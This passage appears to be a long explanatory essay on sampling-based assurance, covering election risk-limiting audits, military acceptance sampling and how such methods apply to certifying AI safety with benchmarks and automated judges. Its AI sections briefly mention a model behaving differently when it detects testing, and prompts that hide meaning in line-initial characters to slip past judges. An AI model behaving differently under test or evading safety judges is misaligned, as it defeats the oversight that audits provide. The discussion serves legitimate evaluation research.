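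The values assigned to ballots depend on the voting rule. If a ballot measure needs two-thirds of the vote, each yes counts as ¾ and each no as 0, so that a vote of exactly two-thirds in favour gives an average of ½. In a contest with several candidates, the auditors test a separate statement that the average is above ½ for each pair of a winner and a loser. They test every statement at the full 5% level. They don't need to correct for running many tests, because if the outcome is wrong, at least one statement is false, and the audit can't confirm the outcome without wrongly accepting that statement.

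Elections in which voters rank the candidates are harder to split into statements that an audit can check. In instant-runoff voting, officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and pass those ballots on to the voters' next choices. Auditing every elimination can be very wasteful. Blom and colleagues give an example with 21,999 ballots, in which the first candidate eliminated has 499 votes and the next has 500. A polling audit would need about 13 million draws to confirm that order, even though the order doesn't affect who wins. Their algorithm instead searches for the set of statements that takes the least work to check and still implies that the reported winner won. San Francisco tried out SHANGRLA on an instant-runoff contest in November 2019.

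Researchers are still extending the method. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) covers a system that fills several seats from ranked ballots. In *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026) consider how to check whether a party won enough seats to govern. In India's lower house, that means confirming any 272 of the 543 seats. In simulations based partly on the 2014 Indian election, this reduced the number of ballots needed by a factor of up to almost 1,000, compared with confirming every seat the party had reportedly won.

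### The first audits, in California

Hall and colleagues ran the first four risk-limiting audits in 2008 with election officials in three California counties. Voting systems then didn't support checking single ballots, so the teams counted whole batches by hand and compared the totals with the machines' subtotals. They chose a risk limit of 25% because they mainly wanted to gain experience without too much counting.

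| Contest | Ballots cast | Margin | Batches checked | Ballots checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin County, Measure A | 6,157 | 5.1% | 12 of 18 | 4,336 |
| Yolo County, Measure W | 36,418 | 51.4% | 6 of 114 | 2,585 |
| Marin County, Measure B | 121,295 | 19.1% | 14 of 544 | 3,347 |
| Santa Cruz County, supervisor | 26,655 | 9.6% | 16 of 152 | 7,105 |

The smallest contest, Measure A, needed the largest share of its ballots counted by hand. It was a school tax that required a two-thirds majority, and errors in a single batch could have changed the result. Officials rolled ten-sided dice to pick six of eight batches from polling places and six of eight batches of postal votes. If one batch had contained such errors, the chance that it was among the two left out of its group was 2 in 8, or 25%. No hand count differed from the machine count by more than the four votes the design allowed, so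 the audit stopped.

For Measure B and the Santa Cruz contest, the researchers gave a batch a higher chance of selection if it could contain more error. In Santa Cruz, errors in only two batches could have changed the winner. Giving every batch the same chance would have required counting about 13,000 ballots instead of 7,105.

All four audits confirmed the reported outcome. Counting cost only 35 to 51 cents a ballot in the three audits with published costs, but getting usable data was harder. The counties' election software could display tables of results but couldn't export them in a usable form, so the researchers had to edit files by hand and retype reports. To get subtotals for batches of postal votes in Marin, someone had to copy the database, delete every batch except one, and repeat this for each batch. In Santa Cruz, the hand count included provisional ballots that the machine subtotals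 had left out. The researchers treated every resulting difference as an error, and the audit still confirmed the outcome. They concluded that the methods were too complex for routine use on a large scale. Free software now does the calculations, and Colorado audited a statewide election in 2017.

### What has to be in the boxes

The calculations only support conclusions about the ballots in the boxes. Someone has to make sure that the boxes hold every valid ballot and nothing else. After the 2009 presidential election in Afghanistan, a United Nations team opened ballot boxes in Kandahar and found thousands of ballots for the incumbent marked in identical handwriting, some still attached to the pad. Fryklund notes that the submitted results matched these ballots, so a risk-limiting audit would have confirmed the results. Officials also have to seal the boxes and document who has handled them,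 because an audit can't establish the correct result if somebody has swapped the ballots.

The auditors then need a ballot manifest, a list of every container and batch with the number of ballots in each. Without it, they can't give each ballot the same chance of selection. The numbers must not come from the voting machines, because the audit is meant to check those machines. If a scanner skipped 1,000 ballots and the manifest relied on its count, the auditors could never draw those ballots. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in the batch sizes can invalidate an audit once they are about as large as the margin.

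Making such a list is hard work. Verified Voting's *Orange County, CA* (2020), a report on a 2018 pilot audit, lists it as a challenge, and Fuller and colleagues estimate that it takes 95% to 99% of total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They suggest that officials weigh the batches to estimate their sizes, use the estimates to catch gross errors in the machines' figures, and then count a random sample of batches exactly. In their model of a California contest with a 3% margin, this makes a comparison audit about 438 times faster. The risk limit has to include the small chance that this extra check goes wrong.

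Finally, the draw must be impossible to steer or predict. Officials have to publish the machines' subtotals before the draw, because a cheat who knew which ballots the auditors would read could alter the others without being caught. Usually, 20 people picked at random each roll a ten-sided die in front of an audience. A public computer program turns the 20 digits into a list of ballots, and anyone can run it and get the same list.

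### When the paper itself is in doubt

Stark has become a sharp critic of how officials use the method. In the SHANGRLA paper, he points out that an audit checks only the counting. If the paper trail isn't trustworthy, the audit can't show whether the reported winner really won or guarantee any chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

He mainly criticizes ballot-marking devices, which let voters make their choices on a screen and then print the ballot. In experiments he cites, voters rarely checked the printout and rarely noticed errors in it, even after being told to look. A voter who does notice an error can ask for a fresh ballot, but officials cannot tell whether the voter or the machine made the mistake. A faulty or hacked device could therefore print wrong votes throughout election day, and an audit would still confirm the result. In *ALPHA*, he states that machine-marked ballots are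 not a trustworthy record of what voters wanted.

Others are less strict. Fryklund's guide accepts ballots that a device has printed for the voter to review, and it treats the audit as one of several protections for an election, leaving stuffed ballot boxes and broken seals to the others. Stark also wants a separate check of the paper trail, called a compliance audit, before auditors sample any ballots. But a compliance audit can show only that nobody tampered with the paper after the vote, so it would not catch a misprinted ballot.

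Another reply is that the law generally treats a hand count of the paper as the true outcome, as Hall and colleagues, including Stark, wrote in 2009. By that standard, an audit of printed ballots does limit the risk. Stark now objects that this makes the paper correct by definition, whatever the voters told the machine. He is right about what the guarantee covers, but the audit is still worth doing because counting errors happen with printed ballots too. A county that audits them can honestly say that the machines very probably found the winner according to the paper, but it would need other evidence to say that the paper shows what the voters chose.

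## How procurement rules and election laws came to accept a stated chance of error

Engineers at the Bell telephone system had working tables for acceptance sampling by 1927, and the US Army introduced its own in 1942. Stark published the first method for risk-limiting audits in 2008, and Colorado completed the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017. In both cases, public authorities began relying on the method years after it was developed.

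### How the army took up sampling

Harold Dodge worked for Western Electric, which made the Bell System's equipment, and wanted to know how many items an inspector had to test from a large delivery. He and his colleague Harry Romig drew up tables with the answers. They reported in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) that the tables helped bring important savings in inspection and production.

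Few other companies copied them. *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background*, which opens a textbook on quality control, estimates that only about a dozen mass-production industries routinely used statistical methods by 1937. Most engineers felt their situation was different, and industry had few trained statisticians.

The army was a big enough customer to spread the use of sampling. Richter and Lorber (1994) report in *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* that before the war, government inspectors checked every item the military bought and sent the bad ones back, though Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey used sampling as early as 1934. In 1942 the army published Dodge and Romig's sampling tables for general use, and the government paid for courses to teach suppliers the methods. Richter and Lorber report that deliveries improved and the government needed far fewer inspectors. But aircraft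 makers kept inspecting every item because their safety requirements were so strict.

### How a sampling plan became binding

At first the plans applied only to the government's own staff. Army and navy engineers wrote inspection procedures that ranked possible defects by importance, but the procedures were not part of any contract. In the mid-1950s the Department of Defense abolished them and instead listed the defects and their AQLs in the product specification, the document that sets out what a contractor must deliver. From then on, contractors did most of the sampling themselves and handed over the results with the goods.

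By then the army's and navy's tables and the work of a wartime research group at Columbia University had merged into a single standard, MIL-STD-105, which NIST dates to 1950. Under a later version, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), the armed services had to use the standard, but it bound a supplier only if a contract, specification or similar document cited it. In that case its provisions "shall govern". The contract or an authority named in it set the AQL, so the supplier could not choose it.

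Suppliers who sent bad lots faced a fixed series of consequences. If two out of five consecutive lots failed, inspectors switched to tightened inspection, and the supplier needed five accepted lots in a row to return to normal inspection. After ten consecutive lots on tightened inspection, inspectors were to stop sampling until the supplier improved. A supplier could resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining every unit and dealing with the bad ones. For critical defects, such as those likely to endanger people, the government could demand inspection of every unit and reject a whole lot over a single defect.

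The contract specified the AQL, which isn't a chance of error. The 1963 standard stated that the AQL alone does not describe the buyer's protection on an individual lot, and it included operating characteristic curves. Buyers and suppliers could use these curves to look up the chance of error they were accepting, but they never had to write it down.

Regulations can bind manufacturers who have signed no contract. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tested medical gloves for leaks since 1990. Its inspectors at first used a plan derived from MIL-STD-105, with an AQL of 2.5% for surgeons' gloves and 4% for examination gloves. In December 2008 the agency lowered the AQLs to 1.5% and 2.5% to match international standards. The FDA considers a lot adulterated, a legal term for goods that may not be sold, when the number of bad gloves in the sample reaches a set figure. A good lot can therefore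 count as adulterated if its sample happens to contain too many bad gloves.

Some US farm regulations go further and state the risk itself. One set of sampling rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) puts the producer's risk at a nominal 5%. Under the Code's section on food containers, lots exactly at the AQL pass about 95% of the time.

### Why the Department of Defense dropped its standard

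Under many of the military's sampling plans, a batch could pass with, for example, three bad items in the sample but fail with four. According to Richter and Lorber, contractors concluded from this that the military would tolerate defects, and Congress and the public concluded that it would knowingly pay for them. At the time, American manufacturers were losing customers to Japan, and Deming's case against relying on inspection had become popular with managers.

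In October 1986 the department ordered AQLs out of its specifications. It had to repeat the order several times over the next few years and postponed at least one deadline. From 1987 it allowed only plans with an acceptance number of zero. Staff got little guidance on using them, and many went back to testing every item, which was expensive. Richter and Lorber suggest that people feared the media would find out they had accepted goods after seeing defects in the sample.

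The last version of the standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), was much weaker than the 1963 version. Military specifications were no longer to require particular sampling plans or AQLs. The contractor's own written procedures now determined the sample size for a given lot size. A new clause warned that when a contractor "accepted" a lot under the standard, the government had not agreed to accept anything. Under the 1963 version, the sampling plan had determined whether a lot was acceptable.

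The Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-105E on 27 February 1995. Its notice, *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995), referred buyers to a civilian standard such as ANSI/ASQC Z1.4, which Richter and Lorber describe as the commercial equivalent. The department was therefore not rejecting AQL sampling itself, and the textbook chapter says it switched to civilian standards to save money. An international version, ISO 2859, is used in foreign trade, and ASTM has kept the old military plans in its own standards. Some references to the old standard were never updated. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicable specifications, and referenced material*, a shipping rule on releases for lifesaving equipment, still incorporated MIL-STD-105 in February 2026. It refers to the issue in effect when the equipment is made, although no issue has been in effect since 1995.

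The Department of Defense then issued a new military standard, *DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996), which favors process control over sampling and which ASTM later adapted. Suppliers whose processes are not yet good enough use zero-failure plans. In *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*, Liuzza and Pap defend these plans mainly for the message they send suppliers. They argue that a supplier allowed one bad item in a sample of 100 will naturally conclude that the customer finds a 1% defect rate acceptable. The department was aiming for between 1 and 100 bad items per million, so even one in a small sample is good evidence that the lot falls short.

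They are right about samples with failures, but a sample without failures shows very little. By the rule of three, an inspector would have to check about 30,000 items and find no defects to rule out defect rates above 100 per million at 95% confidence. Liuzza and Pap accept that samples are fairly weak evidence, and write that the department is only secondarily interested in the plans' operating characteristic curves. The military still sampled goods, but it had largely stopped using samples to limit the chance of error to a chosen figure.

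Both accounts of this change come from people who helped bring it about. Lorber set up an army task force on the matter in 1989, and Pap chaired it. The dates are well documented, but the claim that AQLs made suppliers complacent rests largely on their word.

### Two numbers in a European law

The European Measuring Instruments Directive covers gas and electricity meters, taximeters, weighing machines and other instruments that fair trade depends on. Under two of its procedures, an officially approved body can check a manufacturer's products by testing either every instrument or a random sample from each lot.

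For the second option, the directive specifies two points on the operating characteristic curve. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (Müller, 2019) quotes the first requirement, that the plan ensure "a level of quality corresponding to a probability of acceptance of 95%", with less than 1% of instruments failing to conform. The plan must also ensure a level of quality corresponding to a 5% probability of acceptance, with less than 7% failing to conform.

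It is unclear whom the 95% condition protects. The European Cooperation in Legal Metrology (WELMEC), which publishes guidance on the directive, reads it as a restriction on what may pass. On this reading, the share of bad instruments at which a lot passes 95% of the time must be below 1%. A lot with exactly 1% bad instruments must then pass less than 95% of the time, so the producer's risk is at least 5% and has no upper limit.

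Klauenberg and colleagues read the same condition as protecting the producer, so a lot in which at most 1% of the instruments are bad must pass at least 95% of the time. The two readings allow different plans, as the table shows for very large lots.

| Plan | Lots with 1% bad that pass | Lots with 7% bad that pass | Allowed by WELMEC's reading | Allowed by the producer-protecting reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
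| (42, 0) | 65.6% | 4.8% | Yes | No |
| (88, 2) | 94.1% | 4.9% | Yes | No |
| (109, 3) | 97.6% | 4.9% | No | Yes |
| (800, 10) | about 82% | almost none | Yes | No |

Both readings protect the consumer equally, because each limits the chance of passing a lot with 7% bad instruments to about 5%. They differ in how often a manufacturer can have a good lot rejected. Official guidance recommends the plan (800, 10) for lots of 150,001 to 500,000 instruments. A lot with 2% bad instruments passes this plan only about 8% of the time, although the directive's stated limit is 7%.

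The grammar supports WELMEC's reading. The condition about 7% has the same wording, and everyone agrees that it restricts what may pass. But the reading has some absurd results. Suppose an inspector tests all 100 instruments in a lot and allows one bad one. Every lot that passes has at most 1% bad instruments, yet the reading forbids the plan because a lot with exactly 1% bad would always pass, when it is required to pass less than 95% of the time.

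Müller, who worked for the Bavarian weights and measures office, first looked for the most economical plans under the official reading, but already thought it more reasonable to cap both risks. He later joined Klauenberg in proposing new wording, under which a lot with 1% bad instruments or fewer would pass with a probability of "no less than 95%", and one with 7% or more with a probability of "no more than 5%". Their version seems clearly better, whichever side the original drafters meant to protect. Klauenberg and colleagues also question whether one pair of limits can suit every instrument, since a faulty power meter in a nuclear plant can do far more harm than a mismarked drinking cup.

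Even so, a law with badly worded numbers gives people something definite to argue about. A 2008 European regulation on checking goods already on the market asked only for "adequate samples". Hendrikx and Tuneski (2019), in *The Need for Adequate Sampling in a Well-Functioning Market Surveillance System*, point out that each country's authorities could decide what was adequate. They worry that some countries would demand much larger samples than others, which would make the system harder for businesses and the public to accept. For this kind of check, they suggest a confidence level of 80% or less, well below the 95% that most people would probably assume.

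### Colorado's audit law

Colorado's legislature ordered risk-limiting audits in 2009, a year after the first trials in California. According to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*, the lawmakers reasoned that such audits require little work when the margin is wide and more when it is narrow.

Colorado counties didn't have to carry out risk-limiting audits until November 2017. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs* attributes the delay to technology that wasn't ready. This is plausible, given the trouble the California teams had with the voting systems of the time. After the first audit, Secretary of State Wayne Williams admitted in his office's *A new kind of election audit* (2017) that officials had been "a little anxious because this has never been done before".

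Section 1-7-515 of Colorado's laws defines an "incorrect outcome" as one that is inconsistent with what a full recount would produce. It defines a "risk-limiting audit" as a procedure that uses statistical methods and is designed "to limit to acceptable levels the risk of certifying" such an outcome. The law therefore openly accepts some risk that officials will certify the wrong winner, but it does not specify how much.

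Colorado's secretary of state sets the risk limits and, under *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023), must publish them at least 32 days before election day. For audits that compare ballots with the machine's records, the limit can be at most 5% for statewide contests and 10% for countywide ones. The rule also specifies that people must do the final count. The statute refers only to a full recount, and machines doing that recount could repeat their own mistake.

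The secretary has to consult "recognized statistical experts," equipment vendors and county clerks when writing these rules. The statute doesn't oblige the secretary to follow their advice, but the statisticians' influence shows in Rule 25, which takes its formulas from an introduction to risk-limiting audits by Lindeman and Stark and from Stark's online tools. The rule makes specific versions of both part of the regulation. Military contracts gave legal force to the tables in MIL-STD-105 in much the same way.

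Colorado started with a risk limit of 9% and, according to the state, lowered it to 3% as counties became more comfortable with the procedure. In a contest with a 10% margin, the zero-failure rule requires 47 matching ballots for a limit of 9% and 69 for a limit of 3%. In such a contest, officials could therefore cut the maximum chance of confirming a wrong outcome by two-thirds by checking only about 50% more ballots.

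The limit applies only to the contests the secretary selects. In a general election, these must include at least one statewide contest and at least one other contest in each county. The secretary must consider both how close each contest is and whether the clerks can finish on time, so a very close local race may get no guarantee. The secretary can also change any of the rule's audit requirements by order.

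Rule 25 defines the risk limit correctly, but the state tells readers on its public page that after an audit there is a high probability that the reported winners are right, which is the misreading Fryklund warns observers about. The state also reports there that none of the discrepancies found in its audits came from a voting system switching votes or otherwise malfunctioning. The most common cause is that someone fetched the wrong ballot. Colorado has therefore apparently never found out how the public would react to an audit that overturned a result.

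Rhode Island, Virginia and Nevada followed between 2017 and 2019 with their own laws requiring risk-limiting audits. Legislatures keep amending these laws, so Verified Voting's online database is a more reliable guide to current requirements than any fixed list. Colorado still required the audits in late 2025, but it allowed a weaker substitute, which lawmakers clarified in 2024. A county that can't perform a risk-limiting audit must usually do the older kind and check at least 5% of its voting devices by hand.

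### What the two histories have in common

The best-documented reason for accepting sampling in both cases is to save work. Sampling let the military use fewer inspectors, and Colorado's lawmakers wrote the efficient use of resources into the statute. In procurement, sampling replaced the inspection of every item. Colorado's law instead compares risk-limiting audits with traditional audits, which were also partial checks, and in a close contest a risk-limiting audit can easily take more work than a traditional one. Avoiding the work of a full check was clearly important to the military's decision, but in Colorado the full hand count mattered mostly as a fallback.

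Rule 25 includes that fallback in its definition of a risk-limiting audit. Procurement shows that sampling can be accepted without a complete check to fall back on, since the military also sampled goods that testing destroys, such as bullets. But the buyer must be willing to refuse a lot that fails. Liuzza and Pap complain that under the AQL system, both sides became skilled at explaining away failed lots as statistical flukes, and the military then bought them anyway. If that was common, the stated risks no longer matched the military's actual risks.

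In nearly all these cases, someone other than the party hoping to pass chose the limit. The buyer set the AQL, the FDA sets the limits for gloves, and Colorado's secretary of state sets the risk limit for audits that counties carry out. The same body can set the limit and do the testing, as the FDA does and the army did during the war. The exception is the 1989 military standard, which let contractors choose more of the plan themselves and stopped treating a pass as binding on the government. No document states that the first change caused the second, but it would be a sensible response.

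Both systems also define an error. The military counted any departure from the specification, and Colorado counts any result that differs from that of a full recount. Neither method could work without such a definition, though there is no direct evidence that it helped persuade anyone. There is better evidence that poor wording can do damage. Richter and Lorber write that the term "acceptable quality level" itself became onerous, and many civilian standards now use "acceptance quality limit" instead.

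Early trials probably helped as well. The Bell System had used its sampling tables for years before the army published its own, Picatinny Arsenal had tried sampling, and California's four audits came just before Colorado's law. Still, neither Colorado's statute nor the state's short history of the audit mentions California. The clearest evidence that experience mattered is that Colorado lowered its risk limit after the audits became compulsory, as the counties got used to them.

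The power to impose the method seems to have mattered more than trials did. Statistical quality control had been available to American industry for over a decade when the army, a very large customer, began to insist on it. Colorado's legislature could likewise order every county that counts by machine to take part in audits. The military still did not tolerate every kind of defect, and kept the right to reject a lot over a single critical one. The FDA, by contrast, accepts that a small share of surgeons' gloves will have holes.

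## What counts as the population, the trial and the failure in an AI audit

Inspectors and election auditors sample bolts and ballots that already exist, but when an AI auditor starts testing, most of the uses that the certificate will cover haven't happened yet. Nobody can give each of those uses a known chance of selection, so the auditor has to describe them and then find test cases that fit the description. The auditor also has to decide what counts as one trial, which is obvious for a bolt, and how to tell a failure from an acceptable response.

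### A setting of use, with frequencies

A description of the population has to include how often each kind of input occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why with an imaginary system that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and the supplier has promised a customer in Germany 90% accuracy. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%, so the system passes one test and fails the other. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the system's true accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the accuracy for cats and the accuracy for dogs by the real numbers of each animal.

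A hospital chatbot needs the same kind of description, including how many questions concern medicines, how many come from worried parents and how many are in Welsh. Giving a probability for every combination of features quickly becomes unmanageable. Wiesbrock's solution, developed for driverless trains, is to specify how often each feature, such as rain or a signal beside the track, occurs by itself. The modeller then describes how features depend on each other, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations, and testers draw random cases from the finished model.

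A certificate based on such a model is only as reliable as the model's frequencies. Railways can check theirs against weather records and track maps, but the developer of a new chatbot may have no users to learn from. Wiesbrock also suggests using the model as a requirements document that sets out what the customer expects. This would at least let the two sides argue about the frequencies before the test.

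### How far safety benchmarks are from ordinary use

Most safety tests use benchmarks, which are public collections of prompts not designed to match any particular setting. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public archive of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other but only about 0.06 to the real queries. Scoring similarity by shared words and by meaning gave nearly the same result.

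This is hardly surprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. It shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. As Kaur acknowledges, it doesn't show how they compare with what attackers type, because the archive samples ordinary users, and a collection of harmful requests could be far from their queries and still close to real attacks. Making that comparison would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

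A clean test therefore needs an assumption that links it to real use. The simplest is a limit on how many times as common any input can be in use as in the test. If that limit is five, the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in the test. A run of 299 trials without a failure, which bounds the rate in the test at 1%, then bounds the rate in use at 5%. If the test leaves out some inputs that occur in use, such as questions in Welsh, no limit is large enough. The argument also assumes that the system behaves the same way when it detects that it is being tested.

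*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) shows that one set of tests can support a claim about several environments at once if the environments overlap enough, and that the number of tests needed depends on how different the environments are. It also proves that black-box testing can't, in general, certify rules that must hold on every input, even when the system is only a logic circuit of limited size.

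A small circuit can compare its input with a secret 100-bit password and fail only if they match. There are about 10^30 possible inputs, so a tester who doesn't know the password will practically never find the failure. An auditor can certify that a system rarely fails in a stated setting, but no amount of black-box sampling can show that it never fails anywhere.

Attackers are hard to describe this way because they don't choose inputs at a steady rate. They try things and repeat what works. For them, it makes more sense to define the population as attempts by people with stated skills, tools and time, which also changes what counts as a trial.

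### A prompt, a response or a whole attack

Suppose an expert spends a day trying to break a model and sends 100 messages, choosing each one in light of the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires a different person or a fresh random start, with nothing carried over from the first. If none of three such campaigns breaks the model, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 63%. Counting the 300 messages as separate trials would wrongly put that bound below 1%.

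Fixed prompts can also be less independent than they look. Authors of benchmarks often write a few templates and then vary the wording, so a model that handles one version tends to handle the others. The same problem arose with bolts from a single box. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the average size of a family of related prompts, and r is the correlation between results in the same family. Every prompt counts in full if r is 0, and each family counts as a single prompt if r is 1. With 300 prompts in families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 300 / 1.9, or about 158.

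Kaur warns that the formula is an approximation and recommends putting the correlation directly into the probability model. The beta-binomial model does this by letting the failure rate vary from family to family. In this example, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 12% chance of producing no failures, compared with 5% if the 300 prompts were independent. Putting 158 trials into the zero-failure rule would give 20%. The correlation matters most when a test has no failures, but it can't be estimated from such a test, so the auditor has to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautiously high value.

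### Two system cards

Developers publish test results in model cards or system cards. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. If each prompt is one trial, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the total could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. Users would care about the rate per response, since they receive individual responses.

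Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview uses far more prompts, with thousands in a category. It reports harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference comes from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. The larger test gives a more precise average, but the average still depends on the mix of requests. If half of the harmful requests to a service were about drugs, Mythos Preview's failure rate would be above 12%.

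In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials.

### What one response misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts on different runs. For one model, a single response agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time.

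Some of this instability comes from the scoring. Larsen used three verdicts (refusal, partial help and full help). Counting partial help as full help lowers the average share of prompts with changing verdicts from 25% to 18%, and counting it as refusal lowers it to 11%. The judge, another language model, also sometimes gave different verdicts on identical text. Instability also varied greatly by topic. In one model, verdicts were unstable for 89% of requests for copyrighted material but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

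In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts. With three responses per prompt, 82% of model-prompt pairs showed no failure. With up to 100 responses, failures appeared on prompts that had seemed safe, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 responses.

Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times systematically underestimates the risk. That is right if the auditor wants to know whether a particular prompt can cause a failure, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 14% chance of failing at least once in three responses and a 92% chance in 50. But it isn't generally true of the average failure rate. An auditor who draws 1,000 such prompts and takes one response to each will see about 50 failures, which is the correct 5%.

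For a failure rate per use, the auditor should generally spread the trials over as many prompts as possible, because repeated responses to one prompt are also related trials. Repeats matter more if users can try again. Someone who makes ten attempts at a prompt with a 5% failure rate has a 40% chance of at least one failure, so if the certificate is meant to cover persistent users, the auditor should count each series of attempts as one trial.

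### Who decides that a response is a failure

In an election audit, a person reads the ballot and the law defines what counts as a vote. An AI audit needs its own written rule for what counts as a failure, and reasonable people can write different ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, counted a response as harmful if the model complied with a harmful request, even if its instructions wouldn't work. An auditor worried about real damage might count only instructions that do work, and would report a lower failure rate for the same responses.

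Having people apply the rule to thousands of responses is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually use another language model as the judge. This judge can miss real failures or flag acceptable responses, and how often it makes each mistake depends heavily on the material it is judging. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that take spoken input, compared its judge with human readers on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones.

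Disguised requests can make judges miss far more. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven automated judges on responses to Chinese prompts. All seven caught a smaller share of the unsafe responses when the prompt hid its meaning in the first characters of successive lines. No judge was best at avoiding both kinds of mistake. (People had checked only some of the labels that served as the correct answers. Other language models supplied the rest.)

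*A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels and found that judges did little better than chance on responses to deliberate attacks. One popular attack makes many attempts and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this attack appeared the most successful, but it ranked last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. People labelled only responses that a first judge had flagged, so the study can't be used to estimate how many harmful responses that judge missed.

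### How a judge's mistakes change the bound

Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms to someone relying on a certificate. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time and the judge misses one failure in five but raises no false alarms. The judge then reports failures in only 0.8% of trials, and the system's chance of completing 299 trials without a reported failure rises from 5% to 9%.

| Failures the judge misses | Chance that a system failing 1% of the time passes 299 trials | Correct upper bound after 299 clean trials |
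|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 9.1% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 22.3% | 2.0% |

Auditors can correct for failures the judge misses by dividing the usual bound by the share of failures it catches. To estimate that share, people have to label some responses themselves and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts.

With false alarms as well, the auditor can use a formula that epidemiologists devised in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of acceptable responses that it flags. Then

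estimated failure rate = (share of responses flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses, and flags 280 of 10,000 responses, for an uncorrected failure rate of 2.8%. The formula gives a corrected rate of (0.028 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.03%. The uncorrected rate is nearly three times as high, even though the judge misses a fifth of all failures, because acceptable responses are so common that false alarms outnumber missed failures. Once the true failure rate is above about 9%, missed failures outnumber false alarms and the uncorrected rate is too low.

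The result is still an estimate, and a certificate needs a limit on the chance of error. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the pass mark, the highest share of responses the judge can flag for the system to pass. The judge above would flag, on average, 2.78% of responses from a system whose true failure rate is exactly at a 1% limit. The pass mark has to be lower than 2.78% to allow for luck in the sample and uncertainty about s and f. If people label 100 failures and 900 acceptable responses to estimate s and f, and the judge then reads 10,000 new responses, the formula gives a pass mark of 1.97% at a 5% error level.

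With that pass mark, the audit would reject even a system that never fails more often than not, because the judge flags 2% of acceptable responses. Most of the uncertainty comes from f, which is estimated from about 18 false alarms. If people labelled 9,000 acceptable responses, the pass mark would rise to 2.41% and good systems could pass, but people would then have read almost as many responses as the judge. The 5% error level is also approximate. Feng and colleagues prove that it holds up to a term that shrinks as the samples grow, and they warn that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare.

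### Where the human labels come from

Collecting 100 real failures from a system that fails 1% of the time requires reading about 10,000 responses. An auditor could instead use labelled failures from another model. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if failures are more common among the labelled responses than in the test, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both.

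*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can give badly wrong results when the error rates are borrowed from another model's answers and don't carry over. The paper measures a judge by the difference s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value greatly magnifies any error in the borrowed rates. In one comparison of two models, the corrected result ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

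Training can cause a related problem. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that relying on learned evaluators can break the independence that a certificate assumes, so a system can appear certified while violating its limits. An auditor therefore has good reason to avoid a judge that the developer also used in training.

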